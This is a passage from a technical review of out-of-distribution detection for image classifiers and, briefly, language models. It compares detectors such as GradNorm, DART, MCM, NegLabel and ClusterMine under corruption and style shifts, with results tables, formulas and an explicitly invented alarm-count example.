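The ranking of detection methods depends on the test. GradNorm is slightly worse than the energy score on ordinary images but 8.5 points better on the full spectrum. RAS beats both SHE and GradNorm in the standard test but loses to both in the full-spectrum test.

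SSB-hard, which contains 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21k, is the hardest of the five datasets. On it, the energy score's estimated AUROC for altered images is only 0.36. An operator who lowered the threshold until most altered images passed would let through an even larger share of the images from new classes.

A detector whose performance falls only slightly can still be poor. GRAM lost only five points, but it started far below the other detectors, and a detector that assigned scores at random would lose nothing. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and classifies in two steps, is a better example of a robust detector. Its fall on near-OOD data, from 0.729 to 0.662, was the smallest that Zhang and colleagues observed, and it still performed much better than the softmax score.

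The size of the fall also depends on the share of altered images in the test. On ImageNet-200, the energy score's AUROC fell by 29 points, from 0.875 to 0.590, compared with 17 points on the full ImageNet. But altered images make up a larger share of the ImageNet-200 test, which has about 34,000 of them and at most 10,000 ordinary photographs. The same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.51 for the altered images in both tests, so the larger fall comes from their larger share. Most of the altered images in both tests are renditions such as paintings, so the results reflect changes of style more than slight blurring.

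### What augmentation adds

If training made a network's features exactly invariant to every alteration in the test, altered and ordinary images would get the same scores, and the full-spectrum AUROC would equal the standard one. Augmentation moves networks only a little way towards this. Zhang and colleagues report these full-spectrum AUROC values for ResNet-50 networks:

| Training | Softmax, near-OOD | SHE, near-OOD | SHE, far-OOD | GradNorm, far-OOD |
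|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.608 | 0.612 | 0.830 | 0.835 |
| AugMix | 0.631 | 0.697 | 0.831 | 0.813 |
| DeepAugment | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.789 | 0.763 |
| PixMix | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| RegMixup | 0.613 | 0.647 | 0.812 | 0.800 |

AugMix with SHE gave the best near-OOD result in the benchmark. With the softmax score, AugMix raised the AUROC by 2.4 points, and about 70% of that gain came from altered images. The estimated AUROC for altered images rose from 0.47 to 0.50, still far below the 0.775 for ordinary images. AugMix therefore helps with altered images, as its designers intended, but the softmax score still separates them from similar new classes no better than chance.

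The benefit disappears on far-OOD data. Every augmentation lowered GradNorm's AUROC there, and PixMix lowered it by more than 13 points. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to later research.

A detector can fail this test even when the classifier is robust. Guglielmo and Masana found that methods that edit a network's activations, such as ReAct, ASH and RAS, left its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images unchanged on average. A blurred image of a dog can therefore keep its correct label while its detection score falls below the threshold.

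### What should raise an alarm

Full-spectrum detection assumes that a system should flag only new classes. Others would flag changes in conditions as well, or flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. The three standards agree on the easy cases and differ on the rest:

| Input | New classes only | Any shift | Classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
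| Sharp dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Blurred dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Blurred dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Aeroplane | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Zhang and colleagues give two arguments for flagging only new classes. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something unknown. Second, a flag usually means the system withholds its answer, so flagging blurred dogs discards labels that robustness training helped the classifier get right. Under this standard, the correct decision depends only on the image's class, so researchers can use one test set for every classifier. However, the standard still requires the detector to accept a photograph so damaged that the label is a guess.

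The case for flagging changed conditions is strongest in medicine. Anthony and colleagues count skin photographs with ink on them as OOD, although the diagnoses are familiar. Hospital records can show that an image came from a new scanner, but they do not record ink, so it can only be detected from the image. Ink can also sharply lower accuracy, so failing to detect it is dangerous. However, the ink's colour affected accuracy and detection differently, and the two were only weakly correlated (0.39), so a detector that catches more inked images does not necessarily catch the ones the classifier gets wrong.

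Guérin and colleagues' standard judges a detector by whether it flags the classifier's mistakes. This suits an operator, who has no reason to review a correct label, however odd the picture. But it makes the right decision depend on the classifier. If AugMix training corrects the label of a blurred dog, flagging that image becomes an error, even with the same detector. Test sets also need labels for every altered image, and two detectors are hard to compare if they run on different classifiers.

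Which detector performs best depends on what it is supposed to flag. If altered images count as familiar, GradNorm clearly beats the energy score. If they count as OOD, the energy score would probably do better, since it ranks them about as low as images of new classes, while GradNorm tends to rank them higher. If the detector only had to flag the classifier's mistakes, GRAM would be a poor choice, because Krumpl and colleagues found it no better than chance at finding errors on familiar images, but the softmax score does find many of them.

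Public benchmarks also differ on whether a detector should flag corrupted photographs and renditions. OpenOOD v1.5 requires detectors to accept these images. Zhang and colleagues criticise PyTorch-OOD, another library for comparing detectors, for rewarding detectors that flag them.

A detector can also score well on a flawed test without recognising new classes. Some widely used OOD collections contain visible artefacts from resizing, which a detector can use to tell them apart from the familiar images. Zhang and colleagues left out two such collections for this reason.

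### DART: following the change during use

The detectors described so far apply a fixed rule to each image. DART, introduced in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adapts its rule to the incoming images. It relies on the fact that snow or a dirty lens affects images of familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. Unlike SCONE and Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, DART does not change the classifier. It also needs no labels or stored training data.

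DART keeps two average feature vectors, called prototypes, for each of several layers. One represents familiar inputs and the other unfamiliar ones. It works as follows:

1. Split the first batch into two groups by maximum softmax probability, placing the threshold where the groups differ most, and average the features of each group.
2. Score each image in the next batch by its distances to the two prototypes.
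3. Split that batch by the new score, drop images unusually far from their prototype, and average each group again.
4. Move each stored prototype a fifth of the way towards its new average.
5. Repeat for every batch, and average the scores from the different layers.

If d_F is the distance to the familiar prototype and d_U the distance to the unfamiliar one, the score for a layer is

relative distance score = 1 − d_F / (d_F + d_U)

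Suppose the features are single numbers, with the prototypes at 0 and 8 and a picture of a dog at 2. The picture's score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If heavy snow adds 10 to every feature, the picture moves to 12. With the old prototypes, its score would fall to 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. When the prototypes also move, to 10 and 18, the score is 0.75 again.

The starting split can be wrong, and later updates may then reinforce the error until the prototypes are reversed. Every tenth batch, DART compares the prototypes with the average of the images classed as familiar by their softmax scores, and swaps them if they appear reversed. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, this check raised the average AUROC on corrupted images from 0.743 to 0.777.

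Using several layers also guards against corruption that makes one layer less reliable. Gaussian noise made familiar and new inputs harder to separate in late layers, while defocus blur made them harder to separate in early layers.

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the approach. Let Δ be the vector from the true average of the unfamiliar features to that of the familiar ones. If the variance of the features along this direction is at most κ in each group, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies at most a fraction 4κ/‖Δ‖² of each group. With κ = 1 and ‖Δ‖² = 40, for example, the limit is 10%. The bound assumes that the detector knows the true averages, so it does not show that DART will find them from its own guesses.

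#### What the tests show

In the main test, Lee and colleagues corrupted the familiar and the new images in the same way, at the highest strength. The AUROC values for an ImageNet classifier, averaged over five OOD datasets and, for the corrupted images, over 15 corruptions, were:

| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |
| ODIN | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| Energy | 0.855 | 0.762 |
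| Maximum softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.905 | 0.620 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 |

ODIN, from 2017, rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before scoring it. The methods that compare an image with stored training features degraded most. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score fell far below chance, so they usually ranked corrupted pictures of new classes as more familiar than corrupted pictures of known ones. The stored features describe clean images and can mislead when corruption has shifted the features of every test image.

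On CIFAR-100, DART came second, with an AUROC of 0.777 on corrupted images. OODD, which combines stored training features with a changing collection of features from the incoming images, reached 0.836. The classifier in this test had been trained for robustness with AugMix, but corruption still lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 0.753 to 0.616.

This differs from full-spectrum detection, in which a heavily blurred dog may appear alongside a sharp aeroplane. The closest test to that setting mixed clean and noisy images in each batch, but it added noise to familiar and new images alike. DART reached an AUROC of 0.939 on this test, and the next best method, GradNorm, reached 0.835. When Lee and colleagues corrupted the familiar images at the highest strength and the new ones only lightly, DART's AUROC fell to 0.003, which means it ranked the images almost exactly backwards. The heavily corrupted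 familiar images probably had lower softmax confidence than the new ones, which made that confidence a misleading reference for DART's check for swapped prototypes.

Lee and colleagues consider such a split unlikely when all images come from the same surroundings. That is reasonable for fog or a smeared lens, but motion blur is different because a running dog can be blurred while the parked aeroplane behind it is sharp.

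Detection also depends on the share of images that come from new classes. The main tests used batches of 100 familiar and 100 new images. In a separate test with plants and animals from iNaturalist as the new classes, the AUROC was 0.965 for an even mixture but 0.703 when nine in ten images were familiar. Starting with five evenly mixed batches and updating the prototypes more slowly raised the 0.703 to 0.962. With the same changes, the AUROC was 0.892 when one image in 100 was new. An operator would need unfamiliar images for the first five batches, but would not need labels.

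Processing images one at a time is harder still. After an initial 20 images, the AUROC was 0.937 on iNaturalist, close to the 0.953 for full batches, but only 0.687 on Places, compared with 0.963 for full batches.

### An invented stream of 10,000 images

An operator's workload depends on how many images of each kind arrive, but AUROC does not. Suppose a pet classifier receives 9,000 clean pictures of pets, 900 altered ones and 100 pictures from new, non-pet classes. Its detector flags 5% of the clean pictures, 40% of the altered ones and 50% of those from new classes. The result is 450 + 360 + 50 = 860 alarms, of which only 50, or 5.8%, are for new classes.

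More of the same alarms count as correct by other standards. If altered pictures should raise an alarm too, 410 of the 860 are correct, or 48%. The remaining standard counts an alarm as useful if the input belongs to a new class or the classifier mislabels it. Suppose the classifier mislabels 4% of the clean pictures and 30% of the altered ones, and that within each group the detector flags mislabeled and correctly labeled pictures at the same rate. The alarms then include 18 mislabeled clean pictures, 108 mislabeled altered ones and the 50 new-class inputs, so about 20% are useful.

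Suppose robustness training cuts the alarms on altered pictures from 40% to 10%. The total falls to 590 alarms, of which 8.5% are for new classes. If the same training also lowers the detection rate for new classes from 50% to 40%, there are 580 alarms, of which 40, or 6.9%, are for new classes. Whether this last version is better than the original depends on how one combines the two tasks.

The simplest joint measure is the share of all inputs the system handles correctly, by accepting and correctly labelling a pet or by flagging something else. Averaging this share over the three groups gives each group equal weight. Zhang and colleagues define the aim of detection through a third quantity, the open space risk, for which lower is better:

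open space risk = accepted share of new classes / (accepted share of new classes + accepted share of familiar inputs)

| Measure | Original | Fewer alarms on altered pictures | Weaker detection as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 860 | 590 | 580 |
| Alarms that concern new classes | 5.8% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Inputs handled correctly | 86.36% | 88.25% | 88.15% |
| Average over the three groups | 61.1% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
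| Open space risk | 0.353 | 0.346 | 0.388 |

These figures keep the classifier's accuracy constant, although robustness training should also raise accuracy on altered pictures. The last version is better than the original by most of the measures, but worse by open space risk, because that measure gives the 100 new-class inputs as much weight as the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of inputs handled correctly gives the new-class inputs very little weight. Losing a fifth of the new-class detections lowers it by only 0.1 points, so a designer who optimised it could almost ignore new classes. Wang and colleagues' Outlier-Aware Accuracy does not settle this trade-off, because it concerns the detection of covariate shift.

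#### A shared network or a separate detector

In the last version in the table, the classifier and the detector share a network, so the training that makes the classifier robust also affects the features the detector uses. A designer could instead use a second network for detection. Suppose the second network catches 60% of the pictures from new classes but has not learned to accept altered pictures and still flags 40% of them. It raises 450 + 360 + 60 = 870 alarms, of which 60 are for new classes.

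That is 6.9%, the same share as for the shared network. The separate detector finds 20 more new-class inputs but raises 290 more alarms, so each additional find takes 14.5 extra reviews. The extra work may be worthwhile in a hospital but not in a photo library. The calculation leaves out the computation needed to run a second network.

A separate detector can also train on altered copies. If that cut its alarm rate on altered pictures to 10% without weakening detection, it would raise 600 alarms, of which 60 would be real. Its features could lose useful distinctions, as the classifier's can. But the designer can choose different augmentations for the two networks, so the classifier can learn to ignore a change that helps the detector.

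Neither design removes the 450 alarms on clean pictures, which make up about three quarters of the total once altered pictures no longer trigger alarms. Only a lower threshold or a better score can reduce them, and a lower threshold also makes the detector miss more pictures from new classes.

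## Large pretrained models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned only from photographs of the classes they had to recognise. A model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web has probably already been trained on pictures of blurred dogs, painted dogs and aeroplanes. Such models are far more accurate under covariate shift. They are less consistently better at detecting new classes, and it is harder to say what counts as a new class when the training data may already include it.

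### What "unfamiliar" means after web-scale training

CLIP, the image-text model that SynOOD fine-tunes, was trained on 400 million captioned images. If OOD meant "unlike the training data", few ordinary photographs would be OOD for CLIP. Developers often keep such training data private, so an outside tester could not check which photographs are unlike it.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai et al., 2022) defines OOD relative to the task. The operator lists the known classes, and anything else is OOD, however often it appeared in pretraining. An aeroplane is OOD for a pet classifier built on CLIP, even though CLIP can name it. This definition is practical, but a test based on it mostly measures whether the system can detect that a well-known object is not on the list. A good result on aeroplanes may not carry over to a device invented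 after CLIP was trained.

Pretraining on the test classes can greatly raise a network's out-of-distribution detection score. Li and colleagues tested how well 54 networks could distinguish ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD using the maximum softmax probability. AUROC rose almost in line with accuracy up to about 75%, and varied more above that. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC than others of nearly the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of pictures from ImageNet-21k, so these networks had already trained on the test classes. What they learned may be useful, but the test doesn't show how they respond to new classes.

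A test set can also contain known classes by mistake. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the Places test set overlaps with ImageNet's classes by almost 60%. When a detector correctly accepts one of the overlapping images, the test counts it as an error. Many studies of CLIP still use this set.

### Comparing a picture with the names of known classes

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which produce vectors of the same length. Training moves each picture's vector towards its caption's vector and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "this is a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled pictures of dogs.

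Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the detector that Ming and colleagues proposed, uses the same comparison. If sᵢ is the cosine between the picture's vector and that of class name i, then

MCM score = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

The MCM score is the maximum softmax probability with cosines in place of logits. The temperature τ is usually 1. Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.25 with "dog" and 0.10 with "cat", while an unfamiliar picture has 0.26 and 0.24. Scoring by the largest cosine would wrongly rank the unfamiliar picture as more familiar. The MCM scores are 0.54 for the dog and 0.50 for the unfamiliar picture, which is the right order.

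Softmax can weaken detection in an ordinary classifier, but Ming and colleagues argue that it helps with CLIP because an unfamiliar picture tends to be about equally similar to every class name. The cosine similarities differ so little that, at temperature τ = 1, the score depends almost entirely on how far the highest similarity exceeds the average.

MCM detects OOD images less reliably when the list of known classes is longer, because an unfamiliar image has more chances to resemble one of them. With cat and dog breeds as the known classes, its average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 1.7%. With 100 ImageNet classes, it was 32.6%. For all 1,000 classes, *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports results that average about 43%.

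Training CLIP on a few labelled images does not always help. In the same comparison, NegPrompt did much worse than untrained MCM when it had one training image per class, with an FPR95 of 62.1%. With sixteen images per class, its FPR95 was 37.3%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also found that more training images did not consistently improve detection under covariate shift. It suggests that a tuned model that generalises well may also become overconfident about new classes, but it did not test this explanation.

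### Adding the names of unrelated things

MCM, like any softmax score, leaves no probability for "neither". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, address this by adding thousands of other words to the list. Their method, NegLabel, chooses the words as follows:

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words.
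2. Measure the distance between each word's text vector and that of every known class name.
3. Summarise each word's distances by their 5th percentile, so that one odd class name cannot decide the result.
4. Keep the 10,000 words with the largest values.

The score is the share of the total similarity that belongs to the known names:

NegLabel score = K / (K + N)

K is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the known class names, and N is the same sum over the unrelated words. For example, suppose the unrelated words are "teapot" and "propeller", and τ is 0.05:

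| Picture | "dog" | "cat" | "teapot" | "propeller" | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Aeroplane | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Because K adds up all the known names, doubt between two similar breeds does not lower the score as it does with MCM.

Jiang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 25.4% for NegLabel on ImageNet, far below MCM's 43%. But NegLabel did worse than MCM in a later test by Adaloglou and colleagues, who used a larger CLIP model and six OOD datasets chosen for their small overlap with ImageNet. NegLabel's average FPR95 was 42.2%, compared with 35.2% for MCM. With 40,000 unrelated words instead of 10,000, NegLabel only matched MCM.

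ClusterMine does not need the list of class names. It groups unlabelled training pictures into 4,000 clusters, finds the closest word for each picture, and names each cluster by majority vote. The cluster names replace the known class names in the NegLabel formula, and the rest of the vocabulary serves as the unrelated words. The average FPR95 fell to 25.3%. But the method also changes what counts as familiar, since the cluster names included only 76% of ImageNet's class names. An operator with a strict list of classes might not accept that change.

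With a smaller CLIP model, ClusterMine had an AUROC of 0.803 on near-OOD and 0.896 on far-OOD data. The AugMix-trained ResNet-50 that performed comparably to SynOOD scored higher on both, although it was not trained on web data.

### Accuracy and detection when conditions change

Adaloglou and colleagues also replaced the ordinary ImageNet photographs with altered or newly collected ones and kept the same OOD datasets. NegLabel here uses 40,000 words:

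| Familiar images | NegLabel AUROC | ClusterMine AUROC | NegLabel FPR95 | ClusterMine FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.923 | 0.946 | 35.3% | 25.3% |
| New photographs of the same classes | 0.905 | 0.927 | 45.4% | 31.9% |
| Sketches | 0.931 | 0.925 | 40.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings and other renditions | 0.917 | 0.908 | 41.4% | 37.5% |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.863 | 0.889 | 54.9% | 49.2% |
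| Photographs that fool ordinary classifiers | 0.844 | 0.868 | 56.3% | 42.6% |

Sketches and paintings hardly lowered the AUROC. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the best estimate for altered images was 0.68, though that test used harder new classes and a much smaller network. Captions probably have some of the same effect as augmentation. Training moves the vectors of a photograph and a drawing that both have "dog" in the caption towards the same text vector, so CLIP learns to treat them alike. Heavy noise and blur are presumably rarer on the web, which would explain why corruption did more harm than a change of style.

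In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and detection for an ordinary ResNet-18, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. They also averaged the three models' class probabilities, a combination they call COOkeD. Their full-spectrum test mixes ordinary and altered images in the same proportions as OpenOOD v1.5, so the earlier formula gives estimates for the altered images alone. The new classes come from NINCO, and the detection score is the maximum softmax probability.

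| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, altered (estimated) | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, altered (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 30.4% | 0.777 | 0.52 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 74.6% | 50.5% | 0.769 | 0.46 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.0% | 52.2% | 0.751 | 0.58 |
| COOkeD | 77.3% | 53.3% | 0.822 | 0.55 |

CLIP's features raised accuracy on altered images by at least 20 points. The linear classifier trained on these features was still worse than the ResNet-18 at detecting new classes, and it ranked an altered picture of a known class above a picture of a new class less than half the time. It uses the same image features as zero-shot CLIP, so the difference between the two must come from how they turn those features into class scores. Training that last step on ordinary photographs improved accuracy on them but weakened detection on altered ones.

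Even with a larger CLIP model, COOkeD still trailed in detection on full-spectrum ImageNet. It classified 74.3% of the images correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.754. A plain ResNet-50 classified only 54.4% correctly, but its AUROC was 0.768 with SCALE as the detector. On ImageNet-200, however, COOkeD was well ahead on both measures.

Adapting to the incoming images helps CLIP too. Lee and colleagues ran DART on an unmodified CLIP model, using MCM scores to divide the first batch. Under heavy corruption, DART's AUROC was 12.1 points higher than the next-best CLIP-based detector's.

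CLIP's advantage also depends on the subject of the images. On satellite images, zero-shot CLIP classified 70.1% correctly and the ResNet-18 99.8%. The AUROC for detecting held-out kinds of land was 0.725 for CLIP and 0.949 for the ResNet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that NegLabel was often worse than MCM on satellite images and textures, probably because NegLabel selects words far from the names of the known classes. If the known classes are textures, it tends to leave out the names of other textures, which it would need.

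None of these comparisons involved retraining CLIP with different augmentations, so they don't show whether adding AugMix or mixup to its training would help or harm detection.

### What the largest networks still miss

Li and colleagues tested whether scale removes the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. Their largest network was the biggest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from an internet-scale image collection. On ImageNet-OOD, even the linear oracle trained on labelled examples of both kinds of image had an AUROC below 0.95.

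They treat the missing 5% or more as error that no feature-based score can remove but, as before, this is only the error of a linear classifier. On the other hand, DINOv2 may well have trained on pictures of these classes, which would make the result optimistic for truly new classes.

Practical detectors are much further from perfect. At the usual threshold, a maximum-logit detector accepted 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2. Using the OOD images to choose feature directions again closed much of the gap to the oracle, so the largest networks learn more of the relevant differences than practical detectors use.

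### Detecting the change in conditions itself

Some operators want an alarm when conditions change but the classes stay the same. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detection scores on this task with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, so the results cover a large transformer but not web-scale pretraining.

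| What changed | Range of AUROC over the 14 scores |
|---|---|
| New photographs of the same classes | 0.54–0.59 |
| AI-generated pictures of the same classes | 0.50–0.61 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.50–0.80 |
| Paintings and other renditions | 0.64–0.87 |

Values near 0.5 are appropriate for a system that should flag only new classes, but not for one that should also detect a new camera or a large influx of generated images. The middle layers were best at separating changed images from ordinary ones, and the last layers did worse. This fits the argument that classification training removes differences that do not affect the label.

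Gabetni and colleagues get much better results by learning from a pool of unlabelled images, half of them changed. Their method, S-PUNA, first marks the pool images closest to known ordinary ones as ordinary and the most distant as changed. It then adds neighbouring images to both groups until the changed group stops becoming more varied, and trains a classifier on the two groups. The AUROC was 0.964 for the new photographs and 0.994 for generated pictures. The score for the photographs is surprisingly high given that they were meant to replicate ImageNet, so the classifier may partly rely on incidental differences in how the files were processed.

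S-PUNA transfers unevenly from one kind of change to others. After learning from corrupted photographs, it averaged only 0.636 on the other three kinds. One test used a web-scale network, an unmodified DINOv2. With its features, S-PUNA distinguished driving scenes in normal conditions from those in adverse conditions with an AUROC of 0.828.

### Text and language models

Li and colleagues also tested a version of BART, a 2019 language model, that decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar text. They then used four scores based on its outputs to try to detect sentence pairs from two other datasets. FPR95 was between 95% and 96% for SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. For QNLI, which the paper adapts from questions about Wikipedia articles, the main text reports FPR95 above 92%, but the detailed results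 range from 83% to 88%.

SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, and only the style and subject of the sentences differ. This is covariate shift, so a system meant to flag only new classes should accept these inputs. BART's high FPR95 on QNLI is better evidence of a weakness than its apparent complete failure on SNLI, because the task in QNLI is different, namely to decide whether a passage answers a question.

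BART is far smaller and older than current language models, and it chooses from a fixed list of labels. A chatbot has no such list, so its operator has to define what is familiar by intended use, much as Ming and colleagues do for images. One possible score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of an input:

average log-probability = (1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | earlier words)

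Here T is the number of words and wₜ is the word at position t. This is a density score, so it can fail the way density scores do on images. For a bank's assistant, a famous nursery rhyme would probably score high because the model has memorised it, while a real customer question with many unusual product names would score low. The alternative is a distance-based score, such as Mahalanobis or nearest neighbour, on the model's internal activations. The BART experiment did not test either approach in a large generative model.

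Training on paraphrased text with the same label is the textual counterpart of training on blurred photographs. By the invariance argument, a model that gave every paraphrase the same features could not detect a change of wording, but it might still detect a new topic. Paraphrasing would do harm if it changed the meaning, for example by training the model to treat "the payment went through" and "the payment did not go through" alike.

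The text experiments described here do not test these theoretical predictions. Li and colleagues did not vary BART's training text. The nearest evidence comes from TAG, a method for CLIP that averages detection scores over altered versions of the text prompts. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, TAG with a softmax score had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.689 for MCM, and a far-OOD AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.913 for MCM. But TAG alters the text only when computing the score. To measure the effect of paraphrase augmentation, researchers would have to train the same language model with and without paraphrases, then compare the two versions' accuracy on reworded inputs and their detection of new topics.
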